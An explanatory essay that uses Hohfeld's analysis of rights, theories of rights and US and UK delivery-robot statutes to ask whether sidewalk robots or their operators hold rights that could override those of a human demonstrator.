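# Whether machines can have rights and obligations that override human ones in public space

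## The robot and the demonstration: rights, duties and what it means to override them

Delivery robots are small wheeled machines that carry meals, groceries and parcels along pavements. They share the pavement with pedestrians, so sometimes one has to wait for the other. Whether a person ever owes it to a machine to step aside is partly a moral question, about whether machines can have rights or duties at all, and partly a legal one, about what the company operating the machine may demand of passers-by. Philosophers and lawyers both use the word "right" for several different things, and much of the disagreement about robots in public space comes from confusing these meanings.

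Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, raised the matter through an example in *You'll Know the Drones Are Coming When…* (2016), a commentary on Tony Hirst's blog post of the same title. Hirst had watched a video of a robot making a delivery in Redwood City, California, and wondered whether a driver has to stop for such a machine at a crossing. He found nothing about drones or delivery bots in the British Highway Code. The pedestrian crossing regulations of 1997 give "every pedestrian" already on a zebra crossing precedence over a vehicle that has not yet entered it, so a robot's precedence there would depend on whether it is a pedestrian.

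Downes then turns from drivers at a crossing to pedestrians on the sidewalk. He asks whether he would commit an infraction if he got in the way of a sidewalk drone while demonstrating in front of a political office, and whether the rights of such devices "sometimes trump ours". The first question is about local law, and a lawyer could answer it by checking the statutes. The second is wider, since rights can be moral as well as legal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* entry distinguishes moral rights, which rest on moral reasons, from legal rights, which rest on a society's laws. Someone can have a right of one sort without the other.

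In Britain even the legal question remains open. Living Streets' *Delivery robots taking over UK pavements* (2026) lists Sheffield, Leeds, Reading, Cambridge and Bristol as places where robots now run on pavements with no explicit law on their use. In June 2026 the charity asked the Secretary of State for Transport to clarify whether the robots are legal. UnHerd reports that the government intends to open a "clear, lawful route" to the market for them. Some other jurisdictions have already legislated. Pennsylvania classifies the robots as pedestrians, according to Living Streets' *Delivery Robots*.

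### Three versions of the robot

Downes did not specify what the drone was carrying or what sort of thing it was, and the answer may turn on either. So it helps to run the example in three versions. In all of them a demonstrator stands on the pavement in front of the office, a robot rolls up, and there is no room to get by. (If there is room, the robot can go round and the problem disappears.)

The **meal robot** is an ordinary machine carrying somebody's dinner, and nothing that happens to it matters to it. If the demonstrator does not move, the dinner gets cold, the customer gets annoyed, and the operator (the company or person that runs the robot and is legally responsible for it) may have to refund the order.

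The **medical robot** is the same machine, but it is carrying a defibrillator. A patient's heart has stopped further down the street, and the people around her are waiting for the device.

The **feeling robot** also carries a dinner, but it can suffer, and getting stuck in a crowd distresses it. The example assumes this to see what would follow. Whether any machine could suffer is a separate and much harder question.

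### Owing something and having something owed to you

The question of whether a robot "has moral standing" could mean whether it can owe anything to others, or whether others can owe anything to it. A *moral agent* is a being that can have obligations and is answerable for breaking them. A *moral patient* is a being that others can wrong. A shop window is not a moral patient, because the only one wronged when a person smashes it is the shopkeeper.

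The definition of a patient relies on the idea that some duties are owed to someone in particular. A rich person who gives nothing to charity may be acting wrongly, but no particular person can complain that he owed her the money. Someone who breaks a promise acts wrongly and also wrongs the person he made it to, so he owes her an apology and perhaps compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its 2025 revision, treats this wronging of someone as the mark of a directed duty. Kicking over the meal robot plainly violates a directed duty, and the people it wrongs are the operator and the hungry customer.

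Infants are moral patients but not moral agents. Everyone has a duty not to abuse an infant, who did nothing to acquire that protection, but an infant who grabs a stranger's glasses has broken no duty. Vallentyne, in *Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion*, calls this a "non-autonomous intrusion". The act intrudes on the owner's right to the glasses, but it is neither permissible nor impermissible because no sufficiently autonomous choice produced it. A meal robot that runs over someone's foot fits this category fairly well, which is one reason the injured person looks for the operator.

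Companies seem to be the reverse case. A company can sign a contract, break it and have to pay damages, and people blame companies in a way that nobody blames infants. Yet a company has no experiences of its own, so setbacks cannot hurt it, and when somebody cheats a company the loss falls on shareholders, staff and customers. If that is right, a company is an agent without being a patient. Both halves of that claim are open to dispute. Some would deny that a company is answerable for anything beyond what its people did. Against the second half, the law lets companies hold claims in their own name as *legal persons*, a term for whatever the law treats as a holder of rights and duties. But a legislature can make something a legal person without taking any view on whether anyone can wrong it morally.

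So proving that robots cannot owe duties would not prove that people owe them nothing, nor would proving that people owe them nothing prove that robots cannot owe duties. The feeling robot might well be like the infant, who is owed duties but owes none. Even if the robot is a patient, we would still need to settle its *moral status*, which is how much its interests count for its own sake. One patient's distress can count for much less than another's.

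### Hohfeld's four relations

The American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld (1913) wrote in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* that one of the greatest obstacles to clear legal thinking was the assumption that all legal relations can be reduced to rights and duties. He replaced these two terms with eight, arranged in four pairs. Each pair describes one relation between two parties, from each party's side. Hohfeld chose to illustrate the terms with cases rather than define them formally, but later philosophers have supplied definitions, which the table below follows. The table uses "liberty", another common name for what Hohfeld called a "privilege".

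| One party has | The other party has | Meaning | On the pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Duty | A has a claim that B do something if and only if B owes it to A to do it | A pedestrian on a zebra crossing has a claim that the approaching driver give way |
| Liberty | No-claim | A has a liberty to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it | A demonstrator may stand on an open pavement, and the operator has no claim that she stay away |
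| Power | Liability | A can change A's own or B's claims, duties and so on | The operator invites a customer to open the robot's lid, and thereby lifts her duty to leave it shut |
| Immunity | Disability | B cannot change A's claims, duties and so on | The operator cannot put the demonstrator under a duty to move by painting "Give way" on the robot |

A power in this sense is a legal ability, not a physical or technical one. A liability can be welcome, as it is for the customer when the operator lifts her duty. The last row matters more for robots than it may seem to. A machine can use lights and a recorded voice to behave as if people had to make way for it, and the people around it may come to believe that they do. Neither the machine's behavior nor their belief changes what they owe. Only somebody with the power to create such a duty can do that, and building the machine does not give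 an operator that power.

Each relation also holds between particular parties. Suppose the demonstrator has promised her employer to stay away from demonstrations. She now has a duty to her employer not to be there, but she is as free as before towards the robot's operator. Similarly, the operator may have promised a restaurant to deliver a dinner across town within half an hour. That promise binds the operator to the restaurant, but the demonstrator has no duty to help keep it.

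Hohfeld discusses a nonhuman on public ground in one of his footnotes. John Chipman Gray, another legal theorist, had imagined an ordinance that lets the town constable kill all dogs without collars, and had remarked that the dogs have no legal duty to wear collars. Hohfeld agreed, and said that the ordinance removes the duty not to kill the dog that the constable would otherwise have towards its owner. The rule concerns the dog, but the dog is not a party to any of the legal relations. Basbøll, in *The Virginia Incident*, reads a law on delivery robots in the same way. If a driver must not run over a robot on a crossing, the driver owes this duty to the operator. A claim that a person or company has and exercises through a machine is a *derived claim*. It can be a perfectly good claim without the machine being a patient, an agent or anything else.

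### What a pedestrian's rights would give the robot

Suppose a legislature gives the meal robot every right that a pedestrian has. Virginia's 2017 statute, which Basbøll discusses, comes close to doing this. For now, it makes no difference whether the rights belong to the machine or its operator. Would the demonstrator then have to move?

A pedestrian has a liberty to go along the pavement, so the robot, or its operator, breaks no duty by rolling up to the office. But that liberty does not place the demonstrator under a duty to let the robot through. To infer such a duty because the robot has a "right" to use the pavement, and rights come with duties, is the mistake Hohfeld identified. Gray had written that he has a right to eat shrimp salad he has paid for, since the law will protect his interest in eating it. Hohfeld split this right into a liberty to eat and a claim that others not interfere,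 and showed that one can exist without the other. In his example, the owners of the salad tell X that he may eat it if he can, but they do not agree to leave him alone. X violates nobody's right if he gets at the salad, and an owner who holds on to the dish so tightly that X cannot eat violates no right of X's.

Judges had made the same mistake. In *Quinn v. Leathem* (1901), Lord Lindley called the plaintiff's liberty to earn his living in his own way a right, and concluded that everyone else had a general duty not to prevent him from exercising it. Hohfeld called this inference a non sequitur. A liberty to do something implies only that others have no claim against one's doing it. Whether they should also have a duty not to interfere is, in his words, "ultimately a question of justice and policy", so anyone who asserts such a duty has to argue for it on its merits.

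An empty seat in a cinema with unreserved seating is an everyday example. Anyone with a ticket is free to take it, but nobody has a claim to it in advance, so if two people head for it, the slower one has no grounds for complaint.

One can check this result by replacing the robot with a human courier delivering the same dinner on foot. She has full pedestrian rights. If the demonstrator does not step aside, she can wait, cross the road or ask him to move. He may be rude, but he has not wronged her by staying where he was. A robot with full pedestrian rights is in the same position, so those rights alone do not give it priority.

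The demonstrator's liberty to stand in front of the office also gives her no claim that the ground there stay free for her. If the robot had got there first and stopped, she could not demand that it leave. A different set of rights settles the matter between them. She has a claim against anyone pushing her, so the robot may not shove its way through. The operator has a claim against anyone damaging its property, so the demonstrator may not tip the robot over. These claims protect whoever is already on the spot for as long as they stay, so being there first matters a lot, even though neither party had any claim to the spot beforehand.

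The zebra crossing is different because the regulation there puts drivers under a duty to give pedestrians precedence. People on a pavement generally have no such order of precedence among themselves.

### What a duty not to obstruct would change

Suppose a legislature made it unlawful to deliberately obstruct a delivery robot and allowed the operator to sue anyone who did. A demonstrator would then have a duty to the operator not to stand in front of the robot to stop it. Since a liberty is just the absence of a duty, she would no longer have a liberty to stand there for that purpose. It would be misleading to say that the operator's right had defeated hers. Hohfeld made this point about *Mogul Steamship Co. v. McGregor* (1889), in which Lord Bowen saw an apparent conflict between the plaintiffs' right to protection in their trade and the defendants' right to carry on business as they thought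 best. The plaintiffs were asserting a claim and the defendants a liberty, and these cannot conflict, because the defendants have no liberty to do what the plaintiffs have a claim that they not do. Likewise, if the demonstrator and the operator disagree about whether she may block the robot, one of them is wrong about the law.

How much the rule would change depends on its wording. Downes imagined impeding the robot while he was busy with something else, and a person who faces the office and does not notice the robot behind him would not break a rule against deliberate obstruction. A stricter rule against getting in a robot's way at all would apply to him, but also to anyone who stops to tie a shoelace. And if the legislature wanted robots to have all the rights and responsibilities of a pedestrian, it would be odd to protect them from people standing in their way without giving people the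 same protection from robots.

It also matters to whom the duty is owed. Many places might punish blocking the pavement as an offence against public order, whoever or whatever was trying to get past. That duty need not be owed to the robot, the operator or the customer, so Downes could have committed an infraction even if nobody in the story had a claim against him. If the answer to his question about the infraction is yes, that alone would not mean that a device had a right, let alone one that overrode his.

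People who know that a robot always stops for them have little reason to make way for it, which creates practical pressure for some rule of this kind. In *Autonomous delivery robots*, Basu, Omotubora and Fox (2024) draw on game theory to argue that a robot sharing space with pedestrians must be able to make credible threats of at least small harms. They suggest that robots could count as pedestrians under existing law, and they propose "robot self-defence" and the right to property as grounds for inflicting these "small penalties". In Hohfeld's terms, they are asking for a liberty, which means removing the duty not to hurt people slightly. Hohfeld himself used self-defence to illustrate how a liberty arises: when X puts Y in fear of bodily harm, Y's duty not to use force against X lapses to the extent that Y needs force to repel the attack. But a demonstrator who stands still is not attacking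 anybody, and at first sight she is not damaging or taking any property. Self-defence seems to need a prior wrong, and standing in front of a robot wrongs its operator only if the operator already has a claim against obstruction. The penalties would enforce that claim but cannot create it.

### Who can hold a right

Hohfeld's scheme describes the relations but does not specify what it takes to stand in one. Two theories have competed for centuries to answer that question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Kant and H. L. A. Hart among the defenders of the *will theory*, and Jeremy Bentham and Joseph Raz among the defenders of the *interest theory*.

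On the will theory, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. Hart called the right-holder "a small scale sovereign". The owner of a computer, for example, can permit or forbid others to touch it, and a promisee can hold the promisor to the promise or release him. In Hohfeld's vocabulary, every right on this theory includes a power over a claim. On the interest theory, a right serves the holder's interests. On Raz's version, the most widely cited, a being has a right if it can have rights and, other things being equal, some aspect of its well-being is a sufficient reason to hold others to be under a duty.

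The theories give different answers for the three robots. The meal robot has no rights under either theory. It has no well-being, and whatever control there is over other people's duties belongs to the operator, who can let a customer open the lid or call the robot back. Someone could build a robot that answers "go ahead" when a person asks to open it, but if the operator has fixed when it gives that answer, the operator seems to be the one waiving the duty.

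The feeling robot has interests, so on the interest theory it can have rights. On the will theory, it has no rights if it cannot release anyone from a duty, regardless of whether it suffers. The same goes for infants and animals. The standard objection to the will theory is that it implies an infant has no right against torture, which most people find hard to believe.

The same objection arises in the case of the medical robot. The patient whose heart has stopped is unconscious and cannot control anyone's duty. Comatose adults have no rights under the will theory for exactly this reason, so the theory may also leave her, the person with the most urgent need, without any. A defender could reply that a brief loss of consciousness does not remove the capacity for control, or that someone else exercises control for her. The encyclopedia objects to the second reply that nobody has yet explained,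 without circularity, what it is to exercise control on behalf of another right-holder. She can still benefit from other people's duties under the will theory, since not every duty corresponds to a right. But anyone who wants to say that people must clear the pavement because of her right would do better to accept the interest theory, at least for cases like hers.

The interest theory also has problems, mostly because having an interest in something is not the same as having a right to it. A man may have a strong interest in the lottery paying out on his wife's winning ticket, but he has no right that it do so. Similarly, the meal robot's customer wants his dinner and may have a contractual claim against the company that promised it, but it takes a further argument to show that his hunger imposes a duty on the demonstrator or anyone else standing between him and the restaurant.

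A journalist's right to protect his sources is a harder case for the interest theory. Raz grants that the journalist's own interest is not enough to justify the right, and he grounds it in the public's interest in active and independent media. Frances Kamm objects that if the interests of others are needed to justify the right, the holder's interest is not sufficient, contrary to Raz's definition. The journalist's case suggests that a medical robot could have a right of way for the sake of the patient, but this argument runs into difficulty under Matthew Kramer's version of the interest theory. Kramer does not require the holder's interests to justify the right, but he does require the right to do something for its holder that would typically be in the interests of a party of that type. The journalist's right meets this requirement, but a right of way for the robot does not, because the robot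 has no interests for it to serve. The patient is therefore the natural holder of whatever claim there is.

Some philosophers instead connect rights with the standing to make demands. For Stephen Darwall, a claim includes the authority to resist, to complain and perhaps to insist on compensation. Playing a recording that asks people to step aside is not obviously an exercise of that authority. Like the will theory, theories of this kind also have trouble explaining how beings that cannot demand anything could have rights.

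### When one right overrides another

To override a right is to prevail over it in a conflict, so that acting against the right is justified. Two claims can conflict, although one person's liberty and another's claim cannot, for the reason Hohfeld gave. Suppose that the demonstrator has a claim that nobody remove her by force, and that the patient has a claim to rescue from people who can help without much sacrifice. A steward standing next to the demonstrator when the medical robot arrives may then have a duty to each woman, and he cannot fulfil both if the demonstrator refuses to move. Such conflicts are to be expected on an interest theory, because the interests that ground people's duties can conflict.

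Downes and Ronald Dworkin both use the word "trump", but in different ways. For Dworkin, rights trump social aims: a right holds even if some collective goal would go better without it. A city may hope that robots will take vans off the streets and make deliveries cheap, but if a demonstrator has a right to protest, this hope alone does not justify moving her. Downes was asking about one right against another, and calling both of them trumps does little to settle which should prevail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the metaphor by ranking rights as one would rank cards. A driver at a flashing yellow light has priority over a driver at a flashing red one, and an ambulance with its siron on has priority over both. Its next example is closer to the robot's case and harder to rank. The public has a right to protest, and the government has a right to keep order on public property,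 but which right should prevail depends on the circumstances.

*Specificationists* respond that the two rights never conflicted and that people had only stated them carelessly. Fully stated, the right to protest has a long list of exceptions, such as when there is a serious risk to life or when a deadly disease would spread. Each right is absolute within its limits, and different rights never overlap. On this view, the demonstrator in front of the medical robot had no right to stand there once a life depended on her moving. Joel Feinberg and Judith Jarvis Thomson both reject this view. Nobody could write out the full list of exceptions. And if a right already contains the answer to every dispute, we have to decide who should prevail before we know what the right is, so the right cannot help us decide.

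Thomson's other objection is that people can still be owed something after their rights are overridden. Suppose a starving man eats a pie cooling on a stranger's window sill. Even if he was justified, he ought to apologise to the owner and pay for the pie when he can. The specificationist cannot easily explain why, since on that view the owner had no right that covered the case. Thomson distinguishes between *infringing* a right, which is acting against it, and *violating* it, which is doing so without justification. The starving man infringes the owner's right but does not violate it, and he still owes the owner something because the right was real.

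This fits well with treating most rights as *pro tanto* rights, which have weight but can be outweighed by other considerations. If the steward takes the demonstrator by the arm and moves her out of the medical robot's way, he infringes her claim against such handling, though he may well be justified. If her placard breaks, she has a fair case for a new one, and an apology would be appropriate. Specificationists have replies to the objection about the pie, so the debate isn't settled, but the pro tanto view makes better sense of what people think they owe each other after an emergency. It also gives Downes's question a definite meaning. A robot's right trumps a person's only if the person has a right that bears on the case and the robot's right justifies acting against it.

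Having a right does not settle how strong that right is. The definition of a claim that later philosophers drew from Hohfeld's scheme specifies who is owed the duty but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, not how strong the duty is. Proving that the feeling robot has a claim to pass therefore does not prove that the demonstrator must move.

Jeremy Waldron gives the example of antiwar protesters who organise a rowdy demonstration near a Remembrance Day service. They may be acting wrongly towards the mourners but still have a right to protest, in the sense that others would violate an important claim of theirs by forcing them to stop. Waldron argues that having choices of our own would matter less if other people could always compel us to choose correctly. Whether the demonstrator on the pavement ought to step aside is therefore a separate question from whether anybody may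 make her. With the meal robot, it is quite possible that she ought to step aside out of ordinary courtesy, but that nobody may force her to. With the medical robot, the two questions probably have the same answer, because refusing to move would do much more harm to somebody else.

### Three ways for the robot to get priority

On these definitions there are three ways in which a robot's passage could take priority over a person's presence.

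The robot could have a right of its own that outweighs the person's. This is what Downes literally asks about, and it is the most demanding of the three possibilities. The robot has to be capable of having rights, it has to have a claim to get through and not just a liberty to use the pavement, and that claim has to outweigh any claim the demonstrator has to stay. Only the feeling robot is a candidate, and only for someone who accepts the interest theory or something near it. Its distress at getting stuck would have to count for more than the demonstrator's protest, which is far from obvious when the robot could turn round.

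Alternatively, the robot could be carrying a human claim that outweighs the person's. The medical robot is the clear case, and it resembles an ambulance. Drivers pull over for the sake of whoever is inside the ambulance or waiting for it, not because the van has rights. Here too, if a runner brought the defibrillator instead of the robot, the demonstrator would have exactly the same reason to step aside. Where the priority survives this swap, it comes from the patient's claim, and the machine only provides transport. The meal robot also carries a human claim, that of a customer to his dinner, but that claim is against the company that sold it to him and weighs very little against anyone else.

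The remaining possibility is that the person had no right to be where she was. She may be breaking a valid rule against obstruction, or staying after an officer with the power to do so has ordered her to leave. Then even the meal robot takes priority over her, without overriding any right of hers. This does not show that the robot has rights. A person who must not stand in front of a fire exit has a duty to keep it clear, but the exit has no claim against her. A person can also lose the right to stand somewhere from one moment to the next, for instance if the law requires people to make way for emergency equipment and the medical robot comes round the corner. In that case her liberty ends because of the patient's claim, and a steward who asks her to move can cite both that claim and the law.

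## Whether the legal right belongs to the robot or to its operator

One sentence in Virginia's traffic code seems to give rights to robots, although the rest of the statute makes that reading less obvious. Under the Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices*, a delivery robot on a sidewalk or crosswalk has "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian under the same circumstance". A 2021 Axios report on laws of this kind took such wording literally in its headline, *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*.

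### Virginia's law, clause by clause

The sentence begins "Subject to the requirements of this section", and those requirements considerably limit what it grants. A robot may use any sidewalk or crosswalk at up to 10 miles per hour. It may use the side of a road only if no sidewalk is available and the speed limit is 25 miles per hour or less. It must obey traffic signals and must not block a public right-of-way. The ban on blocking has no exception for a robot that someone else has stopped, so if the meal robot stops in front of a demonstration and leaves no room to pass, the robot or its operator may be breaking the law, rather than the demonstrators.

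A second section, the Code of Virginia's *Use of roller skates and skateboards on sidewalks and shared-use paths*, repeats the grant of pedestrian rights but requires the robot to yield to pedestrians "or otherwise not unreasonably interfere with" them. The "or" makes it unclear whether a robot must always give way or may move through a gap in a crowd if it does so reasonably. Cyclists on the same sidewalk, by contrast, must yield to any pedestrian and signal before overtaking. Virginia therefore ranks the robot slightly ahead of a bicycle and behind a person on foot. Neither section requires pedestrians to make way for the robot.

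The robot does not really have all the rights of a pedestrian because, unlike a pedestrian, it must yield to other people on the sidewalk. Its pedestrian rights matter mostly against drivers at crosswalks.

A town or county can also easily take away delivery robots' access to designated sidewalks by passing an ordinance and putting up signs. Violations carry a civil penalty of up to $50. In Hohfeld's terms, the operator has a liberty to use the sidewalk but no immunity against losing it. If a council banned robots from the sidewalk outside a political office, the ban would apply whether or not anyone was demonstrating there.

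The remaining clauses concern the people who operate or use the robot. The robot must carry a number and a clearly visible means of identifying its operator. The operator must have at least $100,000 in liability insurance, and anyone who uses a robot to commit a crime is criminally liable for it.

### Pennsylvania's robot pedestrians

Virginia gives the robot a pedestrian's rights, but Pennsylvania's wording goes further and defines the robot as a pedestrian. PennDOT's *Personal Delivery Devices and Making Editorial Changes* (2021), a bulletin from the state's transportation department, sets out the new definition, which covers an individual on foot, an individual with a mobility-related disability in a wheelchair or similar device, and "a personal delivery device".

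Although the robot counts as a pedestrian, it has lower priority than human pedestrians. According to PennDOT's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, robots must yield to all pedestrians and cyclists in pedestrian areas, which include sidewalks and crosswalks. They have no general duty to yield to cars. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, also allows the robot to "safely navigate around" people. Taken literally, these rules require two robots that meet to each yield to the other or go around it, because both are pedestrians.

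The same statute includes the robot in its definition of a pedestrian but places the operating duties on people and institutions. The "authorized entity and its PDD operators" must run the robot by the rules for pedestrians, keep it off motorways and keep to the speed limits. The authorized entity is the company or university that holds the permit, and the operators are its employees, who need a driver's license.

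### Gunkel and Basbøll

David Gunkel, a philosopher who wrote *Robot Rights*, cites the Virginia law as proof that legal rights are not only for humans. In a 2020 article in The MIT Press Reader, he complains that people use the word "rights" in both moral and legal contexts without knowing what rights entail. He accepts that Virginia's legislators were not trying to settle whether robots have moral standing, but he thinks they gave robots legal rights.

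Basbøll thinks the law gives rights to the companies that run the robots. In the summer of 2022 he argued about this with Gunkel and Josh Gellers, another scholar of robot rights, and had trouble stating their view in terms they would accept. On 28 August he and Gunkel agreed on a statement of where they differ. Gunkel holds that the device itself has a pedestrian's rights and responsibilities, and that Hohfeld's legal relations hold between drivers and robots just as they do between drivers and people. Basbøll thinks the law gives robot owners a right to operate their devices. In his view, other people have to treat the robots as if they were pedestrians, but the rights and duties hold between the driver and the operator.

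Under both readings, a motorist who approaches a robot on a crosswalk in Virginia has to let it cross. The two men disagree about whom she wrongs if she doesn't.

Basbøll's main textual argument relies on another section of the Virginia Code, which gives "an electric power-assisted bicycle or an operator" of one the rights and duties of "a bicycle or the operator of a bicycle". Read literally, this would mean that bicycles have rights. Since nobody believes that, the Code must sometimes name a machine to refer to the person using it, and the clause on delivery robots could do the same.

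The section on sidewalks seems to count against this argument. One sentence gives the rights and duties of a pedestrian to "a person riding a bicycle", and the next gives them to "a personal delivery device". Since the drafters mentioned the person in the first case, Gunkel could fairly say that they deliberately left the person out of the second. But they may have named the device simply because it is the only thing on the sidewalk. Nobody rides a delivery robot, and its operator may be at a desk several miles away, where it would make no sense to give him the rights of a pedestrian "under the same circumstances".

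Another part of the statute supports Basbøll better than the bicycle example does. It contains a list of requirements that begins "A personal delivery device shall". A robot could conceivably meet some of these itself, such as obeying signs, but the list also requires it to carry an identifying number and have brakes. A robot cannot fit its own brakes, so that duty must fall on whoever builds or runs it, even though the robot is the subject of the sentence. If the grammatical subject doesn't reliably show who has the duties, it is hard to see why it should show who has the rights.

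Basbøll also compares the operator to a pedestrian carrying a wooden plank. If the far end hits somebody on the head, the carrier, not the plank, has wronged him. In the same way, the operator's rights and duties could extend to wherever the robot is. Unlike a plank, a delivery robot can navigate "with or without the active control or monitoring of a natural person", according to the Code of Virginia's *Definitions*. But the ability to steer does not make something a holder of legal rights. The dogs in Hohfeld's footnote could also find their own way about, and the duty not to kill them was still owed to their owners.

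Basbøll's appeal to Hohfeld is weaker. He points out that for Hohfeld only persons can have rights and duties, and infers that a robot cannot stand in a legal relation with a driver. But a legislature can make something a legal person. The dispute is over whether Virginia did so, and Hohfeld's scheme cannot settle that.

Michalski, who writes on how one might sue a robot, says that robots are currently property, so anyone harmed by one has to sue its owner. Presumably, if a car wrecks the meal robot on a crosswalk, the company likewise claims the cost of a new one. Neither of Virginia's two sections gives the robot a way to sue or to receive money. Basbøll predicts that a court would immediately dismiss a suit on behalf of a robot, and he is probably right.

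Gunkel could reply that infants cannot bring lawsuits either. John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), describes a limited robot right that forbids others to interfere with the robot without permission from someone with the authority to decide. He does not find the idea absurd, because legal systems already protect people who cannot communicate their wishes in this way. But an infant's guardian has to act for the infant, and a court can step in if the guardian doesn't. The operator of a meal robot acts for itself and can sell the robot, wear it out or break it up for parts. Unless someone can object on the robot's behalf, which nothing in Virginia's two sections allows, the robot's right would be hard to distinguish from its owner's.

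### A robot that has lost contact

A commenter on Basbøll's post raised a case on which the two readings might differ. The meal robot loses its connection to the operator but continues across town, and a car approaches while it is halfway over a crosswalk.

On Gunkel's reading, the driver's position is straightforward because the robot had the rights of a pedestrian before the connection dropped and still has them. The reading creates a problem if the robot then runs into someone. A robot with a pedestrian's responsibilities would be responsible for the injury, but it has no money and the insurance belongs to the operator, so the injured person needs the operator to be liable in order to be compensated.

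Basbøll's reading runs into a problem when the robot loses its connection. Virginia defines the operator as the entity or agent that "exercises direct physical control or monitoring" over the robot, and without a connection nobody is doing either. Taken literally, the definition leaves the robot with no operator to whom the driver could owe anything.

Basbøll replied that the law is clear here. The Code allows for robots that travel without active control, and the markings still identify the operator. The operator remains responsible for accidents and can expect others to treat the robot like any other pedestrian. If the robot is unsafe without a connection, the operator should have fitted something that stops it.

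This is a sensible result, but it requires reading "exercises" as a description of a role that continues even during a lapse. Otherwise, a company could escape its responsibilities by losing the signal, which the legislature can hardly have intended. The original wording would have suited Basbøll better because the Code of Virginia's *Electric personal delivery devices* (2017) required the owner's name on the robot, and an owner remains the owner whether or not the robot is online.

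Pennsylvania's law handles the case more neatly. The Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Definitions* (2020) defines the authorized entity as whoever holds the permit, so a robot that loses its signal still has one. After a company's initial phase, in which an employee stays within 30 feet of the robot, an operator must monitor the robot remotely and be able to override it. A company that loses contact with its robot therefore no longer meets the conditions for operating it. But the robot still fits the definition of a pedestrian, so the driver must still treat it as one.

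A driver cannot see whether a robot is online, so any workable rule must require the same of her either way. Both readings allow such a rule. Basbøll's has to stretch the meaning of one verb, while Gunkel's creates a new kind of legal person and then leaves somebody else to pay for what it does. Basbøll's seems the better reading, at least for Virginia, and Pennsylvania's list of duties also supports it, despite that state's definition of a pedestrian.

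### Does a driver have to stop at a zebra crossing?

Tony Hirst asked about Britain, which has no definition like Pennsylvania's. Regulations made in 2016 replaced the 1997 ones he quoted, but their schedule *Signs for traffic control by light signals, signs for crossings* still gives precedence to "every pedestrian" in almost the same words. Neither version gives precedence to a robot waiting at the kerb, since even a person has to be on the carriageway for the rule to apply.

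A robot already on the crossing would have the legal right only if it counted as a pedestrian, and it probably doesn't. In ordinary English a pedestrian is a person going on foot, and the rule doesn't mention machines. Basu, Omotubora and Fox think existing law might be extended to cover robots, but a court would have to agree. Living Streets says it is also unclear whether a delivery robot counts as a "carriage". The law bans carriages from pavements, so a robot classed as one would be on the pavement illegally even before it reached the crossing.

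Starship's *Do I need to stop at zebra crossings for a robot?* tells drivers that they must stop for pedestrians but "do not need to stop for robots". It adds that the robots wait until the road is clear and would probably keep waiting even if a driver stopped. A company's help page has no legal authority, but Starship, the biggest delivery robot operator, would save time if cars had to stop for its machines, so it has no obvious motive to understate its rights.

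In answer to Hirst, a driver probably does not have to give a robot precedence under either version of the rule. The driver is still not free to hit the robot, because it is somebody's property. The 2016 schedule generally forbids drivers to stop on a crossing, but it makes an exception for stopping to avoid damage to property. The operator can claim that drivers must not wreck the robot, but not that they must let it go first. If a person is walking across next to the robot, the driver has to stop for her.

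The rights American law gives a delivery robot can differ between neighboring jurisdictions. In Virginia, Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington* says that the robots have the same rights and responsibilities as pedestrians. Across the Potomac in Washington, the D.C. Code's *Operation of a personal delivery device* gives them a pedestrian's rights-of-way "except that a PDD shall yield the right-of-way to traffic". A robot that would have priority over a car in Arlington would therefore have to yield to it in Washington.

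### Companies, rivers and robots as legal persons

If Gunkel is right about Virginia, a delivery robot is a legal person at least while it is on a crosswalk. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) describes legal personhood as an elastic concept that legal systems apply to an entity when they find it beneficial. Companies are the familiar example. Michalski points out that the law once tied them much more closely to their human owners in litigation. Courts and legislators gradually came to treat them as independent, and he thinks the same might happen with robots.

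The analogy between robots and companies has limits. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* classes companies as *dependent* legal persons and humans as independent ones. A company can act in law only through people, who may lose money or their jobs if it behaves badly. A robot that moves about by itself is in one sense more independent than a company, but it has nothing to lose if it behaves badly.

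Gunkel and Gellers often cite the Whanganui River, which New Zealand's parliament made a legal person in 2017 as part of a settlement with Māori tribes. Basbøll examines that law on his blog, in the archive that begins with *Robots, Rights, and Writers* (2022), and argues that the rights belong to Te Awa Tupua, not to the watercourse. He calls Te Awa Tupua "basically a corporation tied to a specific geography", rather like an incorporated town. That may not do justice to the Māori understanding of the river, but the case shows that a legislature can explicitly create an unusual legal person, which Virginia's did not do for robots.

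Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argue in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017) that legislatures should not grant legal personhood to machines. They accept that the law could make an AI system a person, but object that nobody could effectively hold such a person to account when it violated someone's rights. They think this problem outweighs any moral interests that its personhood might protect. If a meal-delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's ankle and is the only defendant, she may win a judgment that she can enforce only against the robot, and not against the company that set its speed.

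Virginia already requires the operator to carry insurance that can compensate an injured pedestrian. A defender of personhood could propose that the law require each robot to have its own insurance, which would also compensate her up to the policy's limit. But making the robot a legal person would add only a chance for the company to avoid paying damages above that limit.

Another reply is that people also hide behind companies, and nobody proposes to abolish companies for that reason. This is fair, so the risk of abuse alone cannot settle the matter. The risk is justified with companies because they let many people pool their money and own things together for decades. It is hard to think of a comparable benefit from making a meal robot a legal person, when a company already owns it, insures it and signs the contracts.

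The more serious case for personhood concerns harm that is nobody's fault. A robot that learns from experience might injure someone even though its makers and operator took every reasonable care. Some legal scholars would make the robot itself liable so that the victim has somebody to sue. But a legislature could instead make the operator liable without fault, which would give the victim a defendant with money. In *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018), Estrada suggests another alternative to personhood, in which the law treats robots as agents acting for a principal, as a lawyer acts for a client.

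All these replies depend on the robot being like the meal robot, with no interests of its own. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant weigh accountability against moral interests that they consider highly precarious. The feeling robot's interests are real by assumption, so the balance could be different. But that would not mean the robot should be able to own property or be a defendant, since laws against cruelty protect animals without giving them either ability.

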